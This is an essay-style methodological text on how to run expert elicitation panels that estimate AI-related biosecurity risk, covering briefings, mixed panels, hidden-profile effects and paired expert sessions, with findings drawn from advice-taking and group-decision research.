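People follow advice more closely when they think the adviser is good. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, found that participants took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, though even experienced participants took some from novices. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the weight given to advice was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. If a panellist's estimate is 10% and a briefer suggests 40%, the same suggestion would move the panellist to about 20% after an unflattering introduction and 24% after a flattering one.

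The evidence that people take more advice on hard tasks is less solid than it once seemed. A 2007 paper by Gino and Moore is often cited for this claim, but Moore reports on the Many Co-Authors page *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* that a replication failed and that he is unsure whether the paper's claims are true. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) provides better support. It describes three preregistered experiments in which about 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs. In the first experiment, people gave advice 0.08 to 0.15 more weight when the pictures were harder, depending on the statistical model.

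Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025), in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, found that 177 people took more advice when a task felt harder. When the researchers measured difficulty by how far people's first answers were from the advice, the pattern held for guessing ages but reversed for judging trustworthiness, which has no right answer. The result for ages is the closer parallel to estimating a laboratory success rate, which also has a right answer.

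Most of this research used students and low stakes. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) analysed a Norwegian television game in which 49 contestants played for up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000). The contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58, yet their estimates barely improved. The paper also cites an experiment in which family doctors gave a weight of 0.54 to a cancer risk algorithm. The contestants chose when to ask for advice, which may have made them more willing to use it. A panel that has requested a briefing may be similarly willing, so organisers shouldn't assume that it will give the briefing too little weight.

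### Biologists briefed by AI developers

A biologist is an expert on one half of a cross-domain node and close to a layperson on the other. In Yaniv's second experiment, with 48 people, those who knew less about the questions gave a weight of 0.49 to advice far from their own answer, while those who knew more gave it only 0.17. A third experiment, with 76 people, used artificial advice, half of which pointed away from the truth. The less knowledgeable group gave the most distant misleading advice a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for equally distant advice that pointed toward the truth. The difference may be due to chance, but this group clearly wasn't filtering out the bad advice. Bogert and colleagues also tested advice that was double the true number, and people gave it only 11 to 14 percentage points less weight.

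So biologists will probably accept much of what a developer tells them about the model and resist what the developer concludes about laboratory work. This is sensible if the claims about the model are accurate, but the panel would have difficulty noticing if they weren't. None of these experiments involved scientists briefed by a company, so the prediction is an extrapolation.

Biologists may also judge the briefer by the parts of the briefing they can check. Yaniv and Kleinberger found evidence that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. A developer who misuses a laboratory term could therefore lose the panel's trust on AI, the subject the developer knows best. Fluency in cell culture could also earn the developer trust for claims that nobody in the room can test. According to *Trust is a two-way street* (2025), people who trust an adviser are more likely to follow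 the advice without examining it closely.

It would help if a machine learning specialist with no tie to the developer questioned the developer in front of the panel during the briefing. The biologists could also question the model themselves, using descriptions of failed experiments from their own harmless work, because they can judge those answers better than anyone from the company can.

### Conflicts of interest in both directions

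A briefer's interests don't always push an estimate the same way. The table lists plausible motives, which may not apply to any given person.

| Briefer | Reason to make the risk sound larger | Reason to make it sound smaller |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Impressive abilities attract customers and investors | A high risk estimate invites regulation |
| Safety campaigners | Alarm brings attention and donations | Officials may stop listening after a false alarm |
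| Vendors of safeguards | A larger threat sells more protection | Their own product has to look effective |
| Sceptics | A new danger may confirm an earlier warning | They are known for doubting such claims |

A briefer can influence a panel without saying anything false by choosing which test result to report. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 99.9% on it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that OpenAI got this score with its own harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and that the same model scored 62.7% with the harness of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. A panel needs both scores, because the lower one allows a fairer comparison between models, but the higher one may be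 more informative about misuse, since a capable attacker can also build better software around a model.

Companies also influence who can disagree with them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), a prominent sceptic complained that enthusiasts had got an advance look at the model and sceptics had not. Organisers who want a sceptical briefer may find that the available ones have barely used the model, and should ask the company to give one of them access before the briefing. Sceptics have a stake in the outcome too. In the same post, Marcus said the model's methods vindicated an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade.

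*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice can be sensible, because people who are too trusting get hurt in ordinary life. But a general discount is a poor way to handle a conflict of interest. If a briefer exaggerates by 20 points and the panel gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the exaggeration still shifts the panel's estimate by six points, and the panel also loses most of the useful information. It is better to ask for facts that would be the same whoever reported them, such as the number of attempts behind a demonstration and the results of every test the company ran.

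The final report should name the briefers, their employers and funders, and whoever chose them, because readers can't allow for influences they don't know about. The AI studies in earlier sections relied mainly on written materials, so their organisers were the briefers. Some organisers disclosed what they had supplied, as Righetti did with his draft and Murray and colleagues with their baseline.

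### Why a briefing needs a date

When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March, the leading models scored under 1%, and the paper described the benchmark as the only unsaturated one of its kind. By 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). A panel briefed in March that gave its estimates in September would have relied on a score that was too low by a factor of more than 60.

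Results on these games are weak evidence about laboratory work, and other abilities may improve more slowly. But a biologist can't tell which figures are out of date, so every briefing document should give the date of each test, the exact model and the setup. The day can matter, since Constantin reports revisions to five metrics within three days of GPT-6 Astra's launch. If a much better model appears before the panellists give their final answers, the organisers should brief them again.

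### Measuring the effect of a briefing

The resurvey after the laboratory trial gave forecasters the result and one another's forecasts together, so nobody could separate the two effects. Organisers can avoid this by collecting estimates at more points:

1. Before the briefing, each panellist privately gives a low, a best and a high estimate. Each briefer privately files an estimate as well, which the panel doesn't see.
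2. Two briefers with opposed views get equal time. A random half of the panel hears them in one order and the rest in the other.
3. The panellists estimate again before they talk to one another.
4. They discuss the briefings and estimate a third time.
5. The organisers keep dated copies of the slides and handouts, with a recording of the questions and answers.

The low and high estimates matter because advice can make people overconfident, as the title of *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* suggests. If a panellist's best estimate moves from 10% to 12% while their range narrows from 2–30% to 10–15%, the best estimate has hardly changed, but the panellist now claims to know far more.

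Two briefers work better than a row of speakers with one dissenter. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people discount an extreme opinion when they see only a small set of opinions, so a panel may discount a lone dissenter who is right. But giving two briefers equal time can make a fringe view look as common as the mainstream one, so the organisers should tell the panel roughly how many specialists hold each view.

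To separate the briefing's effect from that of discussion, some panellists have to discuss the question without hearing the briefing first. In this invented example, 24 biologists estimate how many of 100 novices would complete the trial's core tasks using a new model. Half of the biologists, chosen at random, hear a briefing while the other half reread the question. Each half then discusses the question separately. The table gives the average estimates.

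| | First estimate | After the briefing or rereading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed half | 10 | 18 | 16 |
| Unbriefed half | 10 | 11 | 13 |

The briefing's lasting effect is three points, because the briefed half's average rose by six, from 10 to 16, while the unbriefed half's rose by three. A simple before-and-after comparison of the briefed half would credit the briefing with all six. The immediate effect was larger, at seven points, because the briefed half first rose by eight and the other half by one. Discussion then lowered the briefed half's average by two and raised the other's by two, which removed four of the seven points. The written reasons might show whether someone had found a flaw in the briefing or the group had merely drifted back towards its first answers. Afterwards, the unbriefed half hears the briefing too and estimates again, so that everyone's final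 answer is informed.

With so few people, these effects are uncertain. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 8, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 14 for the immediate effect and from about −4 to 10 for the lasting one. The interval for the lasting effect should be even wider, because people who discuss a question together no longer give independent estimates. Several small discussion groups in each half would be better than one large one, but a panel of 24 is still too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect.

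The same check works for the order of two briefers. Suppose half the panellists hear an enthusiast first and go from 10 to 20, then to 17 after hearing a sceptic. The other half hear the sceptic first and go from 10 to 8, then to 13 after hearing the enthusiast. Both halves have heard the same information, so the gap of four comes from the order or from chance. The average, 15, is a fairer summary than either half's answer.

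Asking for a first estimate can weaken a briefing. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had people use others' opinions to estimate the calories in foods. According to the summary in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, participants who couldn't form an opinion beforehand were more accurate, because the others clung to their own. Yaniv's 2004 figures suggest the loss of accuracy is small with a single adviser, but Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel consider it substantial and larger when there are several. A panel that will hear many briefers could therefore excuse a random third of its members from the first estimate and compare their final answers with everyone else's.

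## Mixed panels: what happens when several fields estimate together

A panel of biologists has to take much of a briefing about AI on trust. A mixed panel includes machine learning specialists as full members, so each field can question the other and everyone's estimate counts. Organisers can have the members discuss the node and then each give a private estimate, or have them work as a team and give a single estimate. Separate estimates show how far the members disagree. A team has to agree on one account, which may push its members to combine their knowledge, but a single number can hide a dissenter or a dominant member.

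### The two earthquake studies of the 1980s

The two American earthquake studies that led to the SSHAC procedure seem to offer a natural comparison of these designs. According to the National Academies, the studies began after government geologists warned that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston could happen elsewhere on the East Coast.

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes both studies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, covered 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It questioned many experts individually and combined their answers itself. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, covered most of the same sites. It grouped geoscientists into several teams and questioned each team as a unit about where earthquakes start and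 how often. To estimate how strongly the ground shakes, Livermore again questioned individual experts, while EPRI's analysts chose and weighted the models themselves, without a panel.

At most sites the two studies' mean hazard estimates differed significantly, while their medians were much closer. A few extreme answers can produce this pattern. If five experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 in 100,000, the mean is 10 and the median is 3. Without the fifth expert, both are 2.5. Livermore's results were extremely sensitive to the answers of one ground-motion expert, especially for sites on rock. The two groups' programs gave similar results from the same inputs, so the software did not cause the difference.

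Livermore published revised results in 1993 with a better treatment of uncertainty, but *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS- update and the 1998-TIP* reports that substantial differences from EPRI remained. The sponsors first asked the SSHAC committee to reconcile the two studies, but the committee decided to write better rules for future studies instead of trying to establish which one was right. Budnitz and colleagues attribute such differences more to procedure than to earth science, and above all to how analysts handle a wide range of expert opinion. This was an informed judgement, because nobody had repeated one study with the other's procedure. The committee's sponsors added that strict equal weighting can let a single outlier drive the result.

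These results don't show that teams are better than individuals. The influential outlier came from the ground-motion half, where EPRI had no teams to compare with Livermore's experts. Working in teams didn't produce agreement either, since the NRC notes that the experts' assessments also differed significantly within each study. The dispute ended when a new model replaced both. EPRI, the NRC and the Department of Energy spent four years building it together, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*.

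### Four teams and 10,000 years

A study from around 1990 is closer to an AI node, because its question spanned fields as far apart as physics and political science. It concerned the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a New Mexico repository for radioactive waste from American weapons programmes, 655 metres down in a bed of salt. Regulators wanted to know how likely people were to break into it by accident during the next 10,000 years.

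*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) used teams because no single discipline covers the future of society, and because experts working separately on connected parts of a problem need extra coordination. From 126 nominations, a committee selected 16 people and formed four teams of four, grouping people located near one another and balancing the disciplines. The teams visited the site, worked on their analyses for two months, and returned to give probabilities with help from an elicitation specialist. The table shows the closest they came to a common estimate, the chance of at least one intrusion by drilling or similar activity.

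| Team | Members' fields | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Sociology, law, futures research, physics | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% |
| Southwest | Physics, operations research, engineering and social science, geography | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Resource economics, political science, environmental law, physics | Exploring for and extracting resources | 20.2% |
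| Washington B | Climatology, risk analysis, law and futures research, history | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest, partly because the teams defined intrusion differently. Boston and Washington B both estimated drilling for oil and gas, and their figures differed by a factor of less than four. Hora and colleagues had let each team define its own types of intrusion, so they declined to combine the answers. They considered the qualitative findings perhaps the most valuable result. Two teams suggested considering whether to leave the site unmarked, because a warning might attract the curious. A later panel disagreed, and the first principle in *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* is that the site must have a marker. An AI study that needs a number should fix the definition of the node before the teams start.

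A team estimate can conceal disagreement among its members. The Southwest team arrived with a joint calculation that gave a 4.1% chance of intrusion. When the elicitor questioned the four members separately, their answers implied chances of 3%, 4.6%, 4.1% and 22%, and averaging their answers at each step raised the team's result to 8%. The joint calculation had left out the view of the member at 22%. It exactly matched the answers of the member at 4.1% at every step, and that member may have drafted the calculation or simply repeated it.

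In the Washington A team, too, two members gave the same figures for all eight main quantities, to two decimal places, although they answered individually. A third member seemed more optimistic than the others when asked directly, estimating 7% against their 30% to 50%, but his answers to the separate parts implied 70%. He gave the direct estimate expecting guards to protect the site for a long time, but answered the parts as if there would be none. Nobody would have noticed this inconsistency without both kinds of question.

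Discussion did not always produce agreement within a team either. The Boston team's four members gave probabilities of 85%, 0%, 20% and 20% that people with advanced technology would still know exactly what the site contained after 3,000 years. The average, 31%, matched no member's estimate. The organisers later realised they had forgotten to ask how often people would drill wells to dispose of industrial waste, so they sent the question by post. Three members replied, without giving reasons, and their answers implied intrusion probabilities of 1%, 29% and 82%.

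### Why groups neglect what one member knows

A mixed panel is useful only if its members tell one another what the others don't know, and groups are bad at this. In a 1985 study, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. That candidate was the choice of 83% of the groups when every student read all the evidence, but of fewer than a quarter when each student saw only some of the candidate's strengths. The students in these latter groups still had all the facts between them, but they mostly discussed the ones they had in common.

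Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each member independently has a chance p of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that a fact known to n members comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of a panel's six members independently has a 20% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all six comes up 74% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 20% of the time. Experiments have found similar gaps. In a 1989 study by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna, groups of three or six mentioned 46% of the facts all members knew and 18% of the facts only one member knew.

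*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared facts, by two standard deviations. Groups with divided evidence were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the evidence. *Diagnosing Groups*, a 1996 study by Larson and colleagues, found that hospital teams of two doctors and a medical student also brought up shared facts more often, and earlier, than unshared ones.

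Cross-domain nodes are especially vulnerable because the answer often depends on two facts from different fields. In the earlier example, where a model explains well-documented laboratory faults better than unusual ones, a machine learning specialist knows how much better, and a virologist knows which faults beginners have. If only one person knows each fact and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it, both facts come up in only 4% of discussions. If three people in each field know their field's fact, the chance rises to 24%. A fact that all six people have read in the news, such as a model outscoring virologists on a written test, would come up 74% of the time.

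Specialists also don't know which of their facts the other field lacks. A virologist may think it too obvious to mention that beginners often can't tell a healthy culture from a failing one, and a model tester may not know to ask. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a 2009 meta-analysis of 72 studies, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams with more varied members shared less information, although they usually have more to share. Performance correlated more strongly with sharing unique facts (0.50) than with open discussion in general (0.32). Lively discussion is therefore weak evidence that a panel has shared the facts it needs.

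### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell the whole group who knows what. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion* (1995), Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum had groups of three students solve a murder mystery in which each student held extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of these clues and solved the case more often when the researchers told everyone who had extra clues about which suspect. Telling each student privately had little effect. A mixed panel should therefore hear about each member's specific experience as well as their job title. Panelists can't tell what to ask a colleague from the description "biosecurity expert", so the introduction should include details such as "has watched 30 novices use a chatbot at the bench".

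Asking for a more thorough discussion works less well. The 1989 study also included groups that were told to review all the facts before choosing. With this instruction, groups of six covered more facts, but everybody already had most of the additional ones.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt et al., 2006) reported that groups whose members initially preferred different options made better decisions than groups that agreed, even when nobody had started with the right option. An organiser who knows the first estimates could therefore put people with different answers together. Organisers can also split the panel into several groups to see whether their estimates diverge, as those of the two groups in the Cybench pilot did.

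Even a full exchange of facts may not change people's minds. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found in 2003 that people who had formed a preference from partial evidence often kept it after reading all the evidence, because they considered the facts supporting it more important. This is another reason not to ask for first estimates, but organisers need them to measure what the discussion changed. If the estimates are kept private, people at least don't have to defend them in front of colleagues.

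Most of these experiments gave students written facts and a problem with one right answer. Specialists have years of knowledge that no organiser has sorted into shared and unshared, and a group estimating a probability will not recognise the right answer when somebody says it. The effect probably has the same direction in AI risk panels, but its size may differ.

### A session for the laboratory node

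A proposed panel based on these findings would estimate how novices would do in the 2025 trial with today's best models, the same question as in the SSHAC proposal. It would include three people who test language models, three virologists who train beginners, and two people who have watched novices use models for practical work.

A few days before the meeting, each panellist privately gives a low, a best and a high estimate. They also estimate two parts of the answer: the share of novices who would arrive at a sound plan for all three tasks, and the share of those who would then succeed at the bench. Finally, each lists up to five relevant facts that people in the other fields may not know. The organisers merge the lists, remove the names, and ask everyone to tick the facts they already knew. Facts ticked by people from only one field go on the agenda.

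| Stage | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows what | 10 | The facilitator announces each person's experience and which facts they will present. Nobody mentions an estimate. |
| Laboratory facts | 30 | Virologists explain where beginners fail, how soon they notice, and how often they recover. |
| AI facts | 30 | Model testers report how often current models correct a bad plan, ask for missing details or misread a photograph. |
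| Facts about use | 20 | The observers describe what novices ask, what they leave out and when they stop asking. |
| Questions across fields | 45 | Everyone puts at least one question to each of the other fields. Someone from the asker's field then restates the answer in their own words. |
| Second estimates | 20 | Each panellist privately estimates the total and both parts again, with reasons. |
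| Numbers | 45 | The facilitator shows the anonymous estimates. The panel discusses them, and each person gives a final private estimate. |

The session takes 200 minutes without breaks. The restatement is the easiest step to cut, but it shows immediately whether an expert from the other field has understood a fact. A virologist might restate "the model corrects 70% of bad plans" as "70% of beginners will have a good plan", which doesn't follow, because some beginners would have had a good plan anyway and others will ignore the correction.

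A team version could use the same stages up to the second estimates and then have the panel agree on one figure. The panel should still publish the private estimates, because an agreed figure can hide one member's disagreement, as the Southwest team's figure did.

### Telling learning from deference

If the virologists' estimates move towards the model testers', the virologists may have learned something or may simply have deferred. The order of the session partly separates these explanations. Participants don't see each other's estimates until everyone has given a second one, so changes between the first and second estimates should come mostly from the facts, although a speaker's tone can reveal an opinion. Changes between the second and final estimates come from seeing the numbers and arguing about them.

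The two parts of the answer allow a more precise check. In this invented example, three virologists start with the same estimates and then hear that current models correct many more bad plans than they had assumed.

| | Sound plan | Success at the bench with a sound plan | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three before the session | 40% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| First virologist afterwards | 60% | 30% | 18% | 18% |
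| Second virologist afterwards | 40% | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Third virologist afterwards | 40% | 60% | 24% | 24% |

The first virologist changed only the part of the estimate that the new fact concerns, which looks like learning. The second raised the total without changing either part, and probably deferred to someone who sounded confident. The third doubled the estimated success rate at the bench, although the new fact was about planning. This is the most worrying case, because the panel relies on virologists for that number. The organisers should ask what changed this virologist's mind, since a fact from another stage of the session could justify the change.

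Deference is sometimes appropriate. A virologist should normally accept the model testers' figure for how often a model asks for a missing detail, because the virologist has no better source. Deference does harm when people defer on their own subject, or when the final report counts the copied answers as independent support.

To make these checks possible, the organisers should keep:

- the ticked lists of facts, which show what each person could have learned;
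- the total and both parts from every round, under a code that links one person's answers;
- a sentence from each panellist naming the fact behind any change;
- each panellist's answer to a changed case, such as the same model without the ability to read photographs.

Understanding why photographs matter lets a panelist say roughly how far the estimate would fall without them, which someone who has only adopted a colleague's 25% can't work out.

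## Pairing a machine learning expert with a domain scientist

In paired elicitation, one machine learning expert and one domain expert produce a single estimate together, with several pairs working separately. In a panel of eight, a virologist who misses a machine learning expert's point can let it pass, because somebody else may follow it up. That is harder to do in a pair.

No AI risk study appears to have tested pairs. Jackson and colleagues list domain experts, forecasters and simulated experts as possible sources of estimates, and Murray and colleagues have each expert estimate individually. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends biological risk panels with several kinds of expertise, but leaves it to biosecurity experts to translate benchmark scores into real-world uplift. The evidence for pairs therefore comes from studies of other kinds of judgement, mostly with students.

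### How a session would run

Suppose the question is again what share of novices would complete the 2025 trial's three core tasks with today's best models. A session might take two and a half hours, with a facilitator keeping records.

1. Each partner privately estimates the node and its main parts, giving a low, a best and a high figure with reasons. Only the facilitator sees these.
2. Each partner writes three questions for the other, choosing ones whose answers could change their own estimate.
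3. The partners answer each other's questions, each covering the facts that their field would present in the mixed panel session.
4. Together they write an account of a novice's eight weeks, stage by stage, with the chance of getting through each stage. They note which of them knows about each stage and mark any that neither does.
5. They agree on one low, one best and one high figure.
6. Each partner privately records the figure they would now give alone, and any remaining disagreement.

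The partners make private estimates before they talk because *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2017) found that pairs who skipped this step considered a narrower range of answers and were less accurate. When pairs did make private estimates first, discussion helped remove very large errors on questions with a wide range of possible answers, but only matched simple averaging on bounded scales. Percentages are bounded, so discussion may add little when the partners start at 20% and 40%. It could add more when they start at 0.1% and 10%, which differ by a factor of a hundred.

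The questions in step 2 come from an experiment in *Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011). Working in pairs, 122 people estimated what percentage of their peers held certain political views. After exchanging first estimates, half of the pairs wrote each other three questions about the reasons behind the estimates, and the other half wrote three reasons for their own estimates. The people who asked questions gave their partner's figures more weight, and the discussion that followed made their estimates more accurate. Discussion didn't help the people who had given reasons, perhaps because defending an estimate had committed them to it. The procedure includes written reasons because organisers need them for their records. Partners don't see these reasons, but writing them down could still make people more stubborn.

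Another of the paper's experiments supports making the partners agree on a joint figure. Business students in 33 pairs estimated nine statistics, such as a family's monthly spending on food. After seeing their partner's figure, they moved only 30% of the way towards it. This reduced their typical error from a factor of 2.4 to 2.1, about what averaging the two figures would have achieved. Having to agree on a joint figure reduced it further, to just under 2.0. Pairs who reached agreement by talking did better than pairs who only exchanged written numbers, mainly when both partners had erred in the same direction, which averaging can't correct.

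### When two people beat the better one

The best-known formula for joint judgement comes from Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*. Two people watched a pair of brief displays and each decided which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how reliably they detected small differences in contrast, and the sensitivity of the pair's joint answers. If the partners accurately share how confident they are, but nothing else about what they saw, the pair's sensitivity can be at most

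s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

If the two members have sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.8, the pair's sensitivity is (1.0 + 0.8) / √2 ≈ 1.27, which is higher than the better member's. If they have sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.3, the pair's is only 0.92, so the better member should work alone. Pairing helps only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger member's.

The results fitted the formula. Fifteen pairs whose members had similar sensitivities did better than the better member alone. In a second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues secretly made the display harder to see for one partner on some trials. The benefit then disappeared, and most pairs below the 41% line did worse than the better partner alone. In two further experiments, pairs gained nothing when they could exchange only their answers, but gained from talking even if nobody told them who had been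 right.

This transfers only in part to a cross-domain node. Bahrami's partners had seen the same display, so each could compare their own view with the other's. A virologist has no such view of what a language model can do, and can't tell a well-founded claim about it from a confident mistake. The formula also implies that deciding everything jointly can reduce sensitivity. If the virologist has a fifth of the machine learning expert's sensitivity on questions about the model, their joint sensitivity on those questions is only 1.2 / 1.414 = 0.85 of the expert's alone. The reverse holds for questions about the laboratory.

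Bahrami and colleagues also considered a model in which partners share their evidence and how reliable it is. The pair's sensitivity is then √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better partner's. For partners with sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.3, it is 1.04. The pairs with unequal partners fell short of this, but they were describing a display that lasted less than a tenth of a second, which is hard to do. Experts can show each other test results and teaching records, so they discuss the evidence in the session before anyone mentions a number. It is unknown whether this is enough for them to reach the sensitivity this model predicts.

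### Partners who know different things

*Perceptual judgments made better by indirect interactions* (Voinov, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2017) is the closest laboratory parallel. Thirty-two students, in pairs, tried to place a pointer directly above a target inside a box on a screen. Partners saw the box from sides at right angles to each other, so each could accurately judge the direction that the other judged poorly. They couldn't talk, but they took turns and saw where the other had put the pointer. The average error was 22.8 millimetres for people working alone from one side and 15.3 for people working with a partner. People who worked alone but switched between both views had an average error of 16.6, which was not significantly different from the pairs' result. If this carried over to AI risk, a machine learning expert and a domain scientist working together could make estimates about as accurate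 as those of one person who knows both fields.

The students still didn't make full use of what their partner knew. The partner's placement had almost no error in the direction the students saw badly, but in their first revision they moved only about halfway towards it. They did much the same when the other placement was one they had made themselves earlier, from the other side, so distrust of the partner can't fully explain this.

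The invented example below shows how the same mistake would affect an estimate. Like the mixed panel, it splits the laboratory node into planning, which depends heavily on the model, and success at the bench.

| | Sound plan | Success at the bench with a sound plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning expert alone | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Virologist alone | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Halfway between the two totals | | | 18% |
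| Each partner's figure for their own part | 60% | 20% | 12% |

Suppose each partner is typically wrong by a factor of 1.3 on their own part and by a factor of 3 on the other, and all these errors are independent. Either partner alone is then typically wrong by a factor of 3.1 on the total. Averaging the two totals on a logarithmic scale reduces this to 2.2, but using each partner's figure for their own part reduces it to 1.4. In practice the two parts are harder to separate, because how novices use the model affects both. If neither partner knows about a stage, they should widen their range for it or ask someone who has watched novices at work.

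Experiments in medical diagnosis offer some evidence that pairs do better than individuals. Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Performance by Medical Students Working Individually or in Teams*, randomly assigned 88 students to work alone or in pairs on six simulated patients with breathing trouble. Pairs made the right diagnosis in 68% of cases and individuals in 50%. Matching up the individuals afterwards and taking the more confident one's answer gave only 57%, so talking helped beyond the chance of having a good partner. *Implementing Remote Collaboration in a Virtual Patient Platform* reports a similar gap, 71% against 53%. But these partners had the same training and saw the same information, so they could catch each other's mistakes, which a virologist and a machine learning expert mostly can't do.

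Researchers have paid less attention to pairs from different professions. *The Effects of Practical Experience on Expertise in Clinical Psychology and Collaboration* (Hauser, Spada and Rummel, 2007) describes a study in which 27 pairs, each with a medical and a psychological member, worked on a complex case by video link. The experienced pairs collaborated less well than trainees and advanced students on most measures, while the quality of their solutions was mixed. Hauser and colleagues had expected this difficulty, because experienced people compress what they know and may skip explanations an outsider needs. The experienced therapists had also trained under older rules, and the study didn't compare pairs with individuals. Even so, a virologist who trains beginners every year may make a better partner than a more eminent one who no longer does.

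Vague questions are another obstacle. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively* (Radkowitsch, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews with seven internists and radiologists. The main problem they named was that requests for scans were imprecise and left out relevant facts about the patient. A virologist makes the same mistake by asking "How good is the model at troubleshooting?" The machine learning expert can answer a more specific question, such as "How often does it find the cause when a beginner forgets to mention a step?", or can admit to having no data on it.

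### How pairs go wrong

A partner may defer to whoever sounds surer. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by Koriat in which pairs relied on the more confident member even when confidence was misleading, and did worse than individuals as a result. Seniority can have a similar effect, since Minson, Liberman and Ross found that more experienced people gave way less. In the records, deference looks like a joint figure that matches one partner's private total (30% or 6% in the example) and also matches that partner's figure for the part the other knows best. A large gap in confidence is another warning sign. In Hautz's study, partners' confidence differed by 1.8 points on a ten-point scale when their diagnosis was wrong and by 1.2 when it was right.

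It may help to have both partners rate their confidence in each part separately, on a common scale. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, one partner again had a worse view. Pairs who talked did worse than their better partner, while pairs who showed their confidence on a non-verbal scale did not. But according to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, partners of similar ability gained less from the scale than from free conversation.

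If the two experts split the difference, their joint figure will be at or near the midpoint of their private ones, which is 18% in the example. The midpoint is sometimes a fair answer, so the facilitator should also multiply the chances in the written account. If the product is 12% and the pair has put down 18%, their figure came from a compromise rather than from the account.

False agreement is harder to notice, because the numbers match and both partners are satisfied. Both might write that the model "solves 70% of problems", when the machine learning expert means that it names the right cause and the virologist means that the beginner's next attempt works. If only half of the correct diagnoses lead to a working experiment, the virologist's figure should be 35%. The sign of false agreement is a term in their account that neither partner has defined by something observable. After the session,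 the facilitator can show each partner the same five short cases and ask them separately which count as solved. If their answers differ, the pair has to define the term and estimate again.

Partners can also share a bias. Minson, Liberman and Ross asked 18 couples of competitive ballroom dancers, who had danced together for an average of 6.6 years, to predict the judges' scores for their own waltz. Before discussion, the dancers predicted an average of 50.6 out of 100, and afterwards their joint predictions averaged 51.4. The judges gave an average of 29.5. Organisers should therefore avoid pairing people who have written papers together. A shared bias is hard to detect from the records, because partners' private estimates may also start close together when both are right. The best check is to compare the pair's figure with those from pairs of strangers.

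### Six pairs or a panel of twelve

Twelve people can give twelve single estimates or six joint ones. If every pair settled on the midpoint of its two first estimates, the average of the six would equal the average of the twelve, so pairing improves the result only if the joint estimates are more accurate than the midpoints. In the experiment with business students, the joint estimates' error was about 12% smaller than the midpoints' on a logarithmic scale. Partners with complementary knowledge might gain more, but nobody has measured that gain for a question like this one.

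Pairing experts takes a similar amount of time to the mixed panel session described earlier. That session lasts 200 minutes, or 40 hours of expert time for twelve people. Six paired sessions of two and a half hours take 30 hours of expert time and 15 hours of a facilitator's time. Two people are easier to schedule than twelve, but if one drops out, the other can't contribute a joint estimate.

Splitting twelve experts into six pairs keeps their estimates more independent than putting them all on one panel. A persuasive speaker can sway only one partner instead of eleven colleagues, and a misreading in one pair can't spread to the other five. However, if only one virologist knows a useful fact, it reaches only that virologist's partner. On a panel, all the members might hear it, although groups often neglect facts that only one member knows.

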